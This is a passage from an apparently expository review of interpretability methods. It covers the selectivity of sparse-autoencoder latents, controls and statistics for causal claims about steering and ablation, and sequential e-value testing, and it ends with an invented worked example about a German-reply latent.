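They steered with the latent that correlated best with each concept value, such as "science" or "past tense", by setting its score to five times its maximum. Probes on the final layer then measured the change Δ in the log-odds of every value. The *selectivity* of the latent for value i is

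$$\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where the sum covers the values of the other three concepts. Suppose that steering with the "science" latent changes the log-odds of science by 2 and those of the seven values for voice, tense and sentiment by 0.5 each. Its selectivity is then 2/3.5, or about 0.57.

Steering increased the target values, but it also changed unrelated ones. The average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the SAE design and the training data. A latent that changed every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, so these latents were partly selective. At a selectivity of 0.25, the average unrelated value moves about half as much as the target, and at 0.84 it moves about 15% as much.

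When the researchers steered with two latents at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so interactions between latents don't explain these side effects. Effects can add up exactly even when a latent isn't selective. For example, if one latent raises positive sentiment by 3 and the "science" latent raises it by 1, steering with both raises it by 4.

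These results need caution because a dose of five times the maximum takes the activation far outside its natural range. The researchers also measured the effect as a change in the readings of probes trained on unsteered activations, and the model's text might change less. The results show that good separation by correlation doesn't guarantee selective steering at a large dose, but they don't establish how much the latents interfere with one another at their natural scores.

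Mueller and colleagues mention a possible explanation. In steering experiments, Arad and colleagues found that the latents that detect a concept are mostly different from those that produce it. The correlational measures may therefore have correctly identified the latents that detect each concept without indicating how well those latents can control it.

### Latents labelled "reasoning"

Labels for broad behaviours are harder to check than labels for words or tenses. Researchers often look for "reasoning" latents by comparing texts that contain a model's reasoning with texts that contain none. But words such as "wait", "but" and "let" are also more common in the reasoning texts, so a latent that detects one of these words would separate the two groups just as well.

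Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a reason to expect such latents from SAEs. They model an activation as a fixed cue plus a varied part spread over many perpendicular directions. If each direction has its own latent, the penalty λ‖z‖₁ lowers every score by λ/2, or to zero if the score was below λ/2.

Suppose the cue has a size of 1, the varied part is spread over 100 directions with a typical size of 0.1 in each, and λ is 0.4. Both parts have a total squared length of 1. The cue's score falls to 0.8, so 64% of its squared length survives. In the varied part, only coordinates above 0.2 survive, and at most about 5% of the squared length remains, according to a bound that Ma and colleagues prove. A trained SAE could learn better directions for the varied part, so they present the argument as motivation for their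 experiments, not as a proof about real SAEs.

They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and in each took the 100 latents whose scores differed most between reasoning and other texts. For every latent, they found the words and short phrases on which it fired most strongly, and inserted a few of them into texts without reasoning. In one version, they put three words at the start of the text. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

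For each remaining latent, a language model searched for counterexamples, which were either texts without reasoning that activated the latent or paraphrases of reasoning texts that no longer activated it. None of the latents passed both stages.

The selection method helps explain why such a high share of latents responded to single words. Ma and colleagues scored each text by the latent's highest value at any token, so a latent that fires once, on "wait", does as well as one that stays active throughout an argument. The standard for survival is also strict, because a determined search would find counterexamples even for a latent that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly. The result is good evidence against calling any of these candidates *the* reasoning latent, but it doesn't measure how closely the best of them follow reasoning.

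Both tests change the input and record whether the latent fires, so they test the latent's label, not whether the model uses the latent. A latent that responds to "wait" could still have a large effect on the text, for example by making the model write "wait" more often. Ma and colleagues also ran a small study in which steering changed performance on reasoning benchmarks very little.

### Why activation and effect disagree

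When a latent fires as expected but intervening on it doesn't have the expected effect, there are at least four possible causes, and they require different follow-up experiments.

The label may be wrong, in which case the intervention changes the output, but not in the way the label predicts. A researcher who measures only the predicted change will miss this, so it helps to also measure the change in the whole next-token distribution. For example, if intervening on "reasoning" latents leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the model write "wait" more often, the latents do have an effect and only their label needs correcting.

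The direction may be inert, meaning that the output stays the same however far the score moves within its natural range. Menon and colleagues' adjective latent is the best candidate, because they varied its score in both directions at every token. Bal's inert latents differ because their scores were already zero on the tested inputs, so ablating them didn't change the activation and didn't test their directions. Running the encoder once before any intervention shows whether a latent fires, which avoids mistaking a latent that is off for an inert direction.

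A concept may also be split across several latents, so the researcher has to ablate them together. Ablating a group can also reveal latents whose effects cancel out, like those Delisle and Tan found. Ablating only one of these latents exaggerates its role.

Finally, the test may be too weak or may measure the wrong thing. Attribution can miss latents whose removal matters, and the logit of "triangle" may not show the effect of a latent that the model uses to interpret a sentence about triangles. In such cases, the same edit to the same latent leads to a different conclusion when the researcher measures a different output. This possibility needs checking first, because an insensitive measurement can make a mislabelled or split latent look inert.

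## Controls and statistics for a causal claim

When an intervention changes the output, the component may not be the reason. Any edit of the same size, an edit to any other component of the same dictionary, or the software that makes the edit might have had the same effect. The researcher may also have tried thousands of components and kept the one with the largest effect. To rule out such an explanation, researchers run a control that keeps the alternative cause but doesn't edit the component. If the effect disappears, the alternative cause can't account for it.

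### The language axis and random directions of equal length

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested whether a single principal direction controls the language of a model's replies. At each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, Srivastav fitted PCA to activations from 20,000 English–Chinese sentence pairs and kept 150 components. The *language axis* d is the component whose scores differ most between the two languages, relative to their spread. The steering edit and its control are

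$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\, d, \qquad h'_{\text{control}} = h + |\alpha\,\Delta|\, r$$

where Δ is the average difference in score between the languages and r is a random direction of length one. A dose of α = 1 therefore moves the activation by the natural distance between the languages. The prompts came from a separate dataset, and the measure was the share of Chinese characters in the reply. These are the results at layer 18 of Qwen with α = 5:

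| Edit | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.890 |
| Language axis, towards the other language | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| Random direction of the same length | 0.027 | 0.866 |

The random-direction control rules out the explanation that adding any vector of this length makes Qwen switch languages. That explanation is partly right for Llama's late layers, where random directions also caused some drift between languages.

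The evidence from ablation is weaker. Srivastav set the score to its mean over both languages, which lies about halfway between them. On Chinese prompts, this changed nothing in Qwen's early and middle layers. In the last layer, it lowered the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.176, and Srivastav concludes that the model defaults to English without the signal. But Srivastav tested random directions only for steering, and steering in that layer often produced repetitive text, so ablating some other direction there might also have damaged the output.

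Redundancy could explain the null result in the earlier layers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed whole subspaces associated with language, and a classifier retrained on the edited activations could still identify the language. A classifier trained before the edit got worse, but it also got worse when the researchers removed directions fitted without language labels.

### Why an isotropic direction is a weak control

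Srivastav's random directions are *isotropic*, so every direction is equally likely. This is the usual choice, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses it. In n dimensions, the cosine between such a direction and any fixed vector averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.014 for 5,000 dimensions. The first-order effect of steering depends on the direction's cosine with the output's gradient, so these random directions should have very little effect. A component with a cosine of only 0.05 would have a larger first-order effect than nearly all of them.

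A second problem with ablation is that removing a random direction can change the activations much less than removing a high-variance component, even when both directions have length one. The variance of activations along an isotropic random direction averages tr(Σ)/n, the total variance divided by the number of dimensions. Suppose that ten directions out of 100 have a variance of 91 each and the other ninety have a variance of 1, so the average is 10. Mean ablation of one of the ten large directions then makes an edit with a mean square of 91, compared with about 10 for a random direction. For GPT-2's first principal component, the mean square was about 740 times that for a random direction.

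A researcher can match the variance by drawing g from a standard normal distribution and using

$$r = \frac{\Sigma^{1/2} g}{\|\Sigma^{1/2} g\|}$$

In the example, these directions have an average variance of about 80. If the intervention removes a subspace, the control should also have the same rank, meaning that it removes the same number of directions. (In the bracket-sequence transformers, random subspaces of equal rank did more damage than the probe directions.)

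Variance matching fails when one component accounts for nearly all the variance, because almost every control drawn then lies close to that component. Leaving out the first token of each text solves this in GPT-2. But in Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that it lowers the first component's share of the variance only from 92% to 88%, so the researcher has to project that component out before drawing the controls.

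Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much the choice of control matters. They steered Qwen3-14B with a direction meant to make it less sycophantic, which they built by averaging activation differences over 128 pairs of examples. Instead of matching lengths, they chose each dose c so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence κ. For small edits,

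$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where v is the direction and F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. The tested direction had an effect of 4.23. The table compares it with 320 controls of each kind.

| Controls | 95th percentile of effect | Controls above 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with the tested direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 |
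| Within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.338 |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 0.577 |

Luo and colleagues made sign-randomised directions by swapping the two members of randomly chosen pairs and averaging again. This should remove the concept and keep the rest of the construction, but a quarter of these directions still had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, and the four that beat it all had cosines above 0.80. The control is therefore hard to beat partly because it often has a substantial component along the direction being tested. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines with the result, which requires no further runs of the model.

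With B controls, of which b do at least as well as the candidate, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

This gives p-values of 0.003 for the first two rows and 0.016 for the third. After correction for three comparisons, only the first two pass Luo and colleagues' threshold of 0.01. The formula also shows how many controls a researcher needs, since five can never give a p-value below 1/6. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used 20 for each comparison and therefore treats the percentiles as descriptive. It reports an average gain of 0.124 from steering and averages near zero for its controls. Random directions are expected to average near zero because each is as likely to push one way as the other, so the spread of the controls is more informative than their average.

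Comparing a steering vector with random directions cannot rule out that the vector merely promotes a particular answer label. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) subtracted the effect of random directions and found an average standardised effect of 4.94 with the original labels, but zero with the labels reversed.

### Other components of the same method

A latent could also have a larger effect than random directions because it fires often and strongly, as many latents in the dictionary do. The control for this is another latent from the same SAE that fires about as often and as strongly but has a different label.

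*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ran this comparison in two small Pythia models. The researchers labelled each latent with the next token most over-represented where it fires, and took the 150 latents with the strongest association in each of four SAEs. They then ablated each latent and computed

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

where ΔL_C is the rise in loss where the labelled token comes next, ΔL_¬C is the rise everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference. Like Bal's ablation specificity, S compares the effect on the target with the effect on everything else. A latent passed if S exceeded 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. Of the 405 latents with enough data and a suitable match, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the matched latents tested on the same tokens. The association therefore carries real information about the effect,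 but more than half of the selected latents still failed.

Some latents may have failed because the test was insensitive. As a positive control, an intervention that should work, the researchers ablated the direction of the gradient of the token's logit. The test detected 90% of these directions in the smaller model. In the larger model, the gradient directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the failures there are hard to interpret. Even in the smaller model, the test's sensitivity to latents may be below 90%, because their effects are probably smaller than those of a gradient. When the researchers activated latents where they are normally inactive, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

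### The same code without the edit

Researchers intervene on a model by running it in code that can edit its activations, and this code may generate different text even when it edits nothing. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, found that Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations when run in such code, but in under 1% when the same weights ran in an ordinary inference engine. They therefore ran both the edited and the unedited model in the intervention code. They also found that using 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic changed the verdict on about one conversation in ten, a larger share than the main effect they reported.

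Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used both an unedited run and a random direction as controls. On some mildly objectionable requests, Llama-3.3-70B asks a clarifying question instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali fitted a direction for this behavior on 50 prompts, removed it from every layer on another 50, and then swapped the two sets. The table shows how many replies contained a question.

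| Run | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted direction ablated | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Random direction ablated | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Ablating the random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies, so the control did disturb the model, but not in this respect. However, the direction was isotropic, and ablating it was probably a much smaller edit. Steering gave a consistent result. The share of clarifying questions rose from 0% at the most negative dose to 86% at the most positive.

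### A direction that failed an earlier test

Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that makes a model capitulate, meaning give up a correct answer when the user objects. They compared activations from conversations about the same question in which the model did and didn't capitulate, and averaged the differences. They accepted a direction only if it predicted capitulation on a question left out of the fit, with an AUROC of at least 0.70 and higher than with shuffled labels. As a positive control, they used the same method to find a direction that separates conversations with and without an objection, and it reached an AUROC of 1.00 in all eight models.

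They then ablated a direction that had failed this test, as a negative control. If removing it also reduced capitulation, the reduction would probably be a general effect of ablation.

| Model | AUROC | Change in capitulation, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

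In Qwen-7B, capitulation fell from 17.8% to 13.0% on questions not used in the fit. Aamir and Bin Adil say that the rejected direction had no effect, and that this justifies reading the Qwen-7B result as the removal of a specific mechanism. The numbers don't support a conclusion that firm. The interval for the rejected direction includes −4.8 points, the size of the drop in Qwen-7B, and the two Qwen results differ by only 2.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 5. The rejected direction also comes from a different model, so it can't show what ablating an arbitrary direction would do in Qwen-7B, where they tested only one direction.

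They also argue that the margin by which a direction passes predicts how much its ablation matters. They tested only three models, and the estimate for the middle one has the wrong sign, so this is a hypothesis that needs further tests. A rejected direction from Qwen-7B, perhaps from another layer or from shuffled labels, would have been a better control.

### Choosing the best of thousands

When many latents are tested, the largest measured effect is too large on average, because the search favours latents whose errors happened to be positive. Suppose that none of 10,000 latents affects a task, and that each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest error averages about 3.9 standard deviations, so the best latent will seem to have an effect of about 0.19. Measuring that latent again on the same prompts gives the same result,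 while new prompts give zero on average. The largest measured effect is also too large on average when some latents do affect the task.

Aamir and Bin Adil scored 784 attention heads in Qwen-7B by how well each predicted capitulation, then repeated the search with shuffled labels. In 5% of the shuffles, the best head had an AUROC above 0.82. A search of this size can therefore produce an impressive-looking AUROC of 0.80 from noise alone.

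The remedy is to choose the component on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. If the researcher also chooses the layer, dose or output measure by its results, that choice should be made on the first set too. Prompts that share a question or a template should be in the same set, since otherwise the test set partly repeats the selection set. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used separate sets of text to train the SAE, label its latents and test them. Srivastav chose the language axis on separate text but took the reported layers and doses from a sweep over the test prompts. This hardly matters when the gap is as large as 0.994 against 0.027.

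Held-out prompts correct the effect estimate for a single selected latent, but testing many latents on them still produces false positives. If a researcher tests 1,000 inert latents on held-out prompts at the 5% level, about 50 will appear to have an effect. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that interventions have this problem too. A common solution is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of inert latents among those the researcher declares to have an effect.

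### Khera's sequential test

Researchers often look at the results while an experiment is running and stop once they seem clear. In an ordinary test at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance of a false positive to about 19%.

Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, addresses both problems with e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Khera builds this evidence from paired ablations. In a simple version, let Dₜ be how much more damage ablating the latent does on prompt t than a reference edit does, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The bettor starts with 1 and stakes a fraction λₜ of the capital on each prompt:

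$$E_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda_t D_t), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_t < 1$$

If the latent does no more damage than the reference on average, no betting strategy increases the capital on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The researcher can check the capital after every prompt and stop when it reaches 20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. If D is 0.4 on every prompt and λ is 0.5, the capital grows by 20% per prompt and passes 20 after 17 prompts.

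For K latents, Khera uses a procedure called e-BH. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{k\,\alpha}$$

The top k latents are the discoveries. Each false discovery adds 1/k to the false share, and the rule ensures that 1/k is at most αe/K, where e is the latent's e-value. An inert latent's e-value averages at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α. This bound holds even if the latents are not independent, which matters because they are all tested on the same prompts.

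On a synthetic task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs at α = 0.05. It found latents in proportion to the size of their effects, so it can easily miss weak ones. On the task with two names in GPT-2 small, it selected 6 of 89 candidates. Under the rule above, each must have had an e-value of at least 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. *Model-X knockoffs*, a method that compares each latent's scores with synthetic copies, selected none. But Khera fitted the copies with a normal distribution, and SAE scores are far from normal, so this is a weak baseline.

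The guarantee requires bounded measurements, and each bet must be fixed before its result is known. The prompts must also be a fair sample of the task, and many versions of one template provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. The guarantee no longer holds if a researcher chooses the candidates by their effects on the same prompts used in the test. It also covers only the intervention tested, so the procedure will miss a latent if self-repair or redundancy hides the effect of removing it.

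*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same kind of betting to compute intervals for patching effects, which takes 10 to 30 times fewer runs than a simpler method that is also valid at any stopping time. The paper clips normalised effects to between 0 and 1 to keep the measurements bounded, so the average no longer shows when patches harm the output or overshoot.

### From a candidate to a verdict

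In this invented example, a researcher suspects that a model uses a certain SAE latent to determine whether its reply to a letter is in German. Before testing, the researcher fixes the layer, the token positions, the reference value for ablation (the position mean on English letters) and the output measure (the log-odds of a German reply), and decides to treat effects below 0.3 as too small to matter. The researcher splits 1,000 letters into two halves, keeping each sender's letters together.

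On the first half of the letters, this latent separates German from English best, with average scores of 8 on German and 0 on English. Running the intervention code without an edit reproduces the normal replies. On the second half, the researcher ablates the latent on German letters and adds 8 times its direction on English ones, which keeps the added amount within the latent's natural range. As controls, the researcher makes the same edits to 99 other latents matched for firing rate and strength.

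| Edit (invented numbers) | Change in log-odds (95% interval) | Largest change among controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, German letters | −0.05 (−0.12 to +0.02) | −0.22 |
| Steering, English letters | +1.10 (+0.95 to +1.25) | +0.30 |

The steering effect is larger than the effects of all 99 controls, so its p-value is 0.01, or 0.02 after correcting for two tests. The results support only the claim that adding the direction can make the model choose German. If ablation had also had a large effect, the researcher could have claimed that the model uses this latent to choose German. The interval for ablation excludes an effect of 0.3, so the model doesn't depend on this latent alone.

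To test whether other latents compensate when the candidate is ablated, the researcher returns to the first half and finds four more latents that fire on German text. On the second half, ablating those four lowers the log-odds by 0.70, and ablating all five lowers them by 1.60. Ablating the candidate therefore lowers the log-odds by a further 0.90 once the other four are ablated. If ablating matched groups of five has no similar effect, the researcher can conclude that the model uses the latent as part of a redundant group. If the two drops had been 1.58 and 1.60, the researcher could still only have made a claim about what steering with the latent can do.

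Ablation can also have a large effect when steering has almost none. That would support the claim that the model needs the latent on German letters, but not that the latent by itself makes the model choose German. Another component may also have to be active, which the researcher could test by patching both the latent and that component from a German letter.
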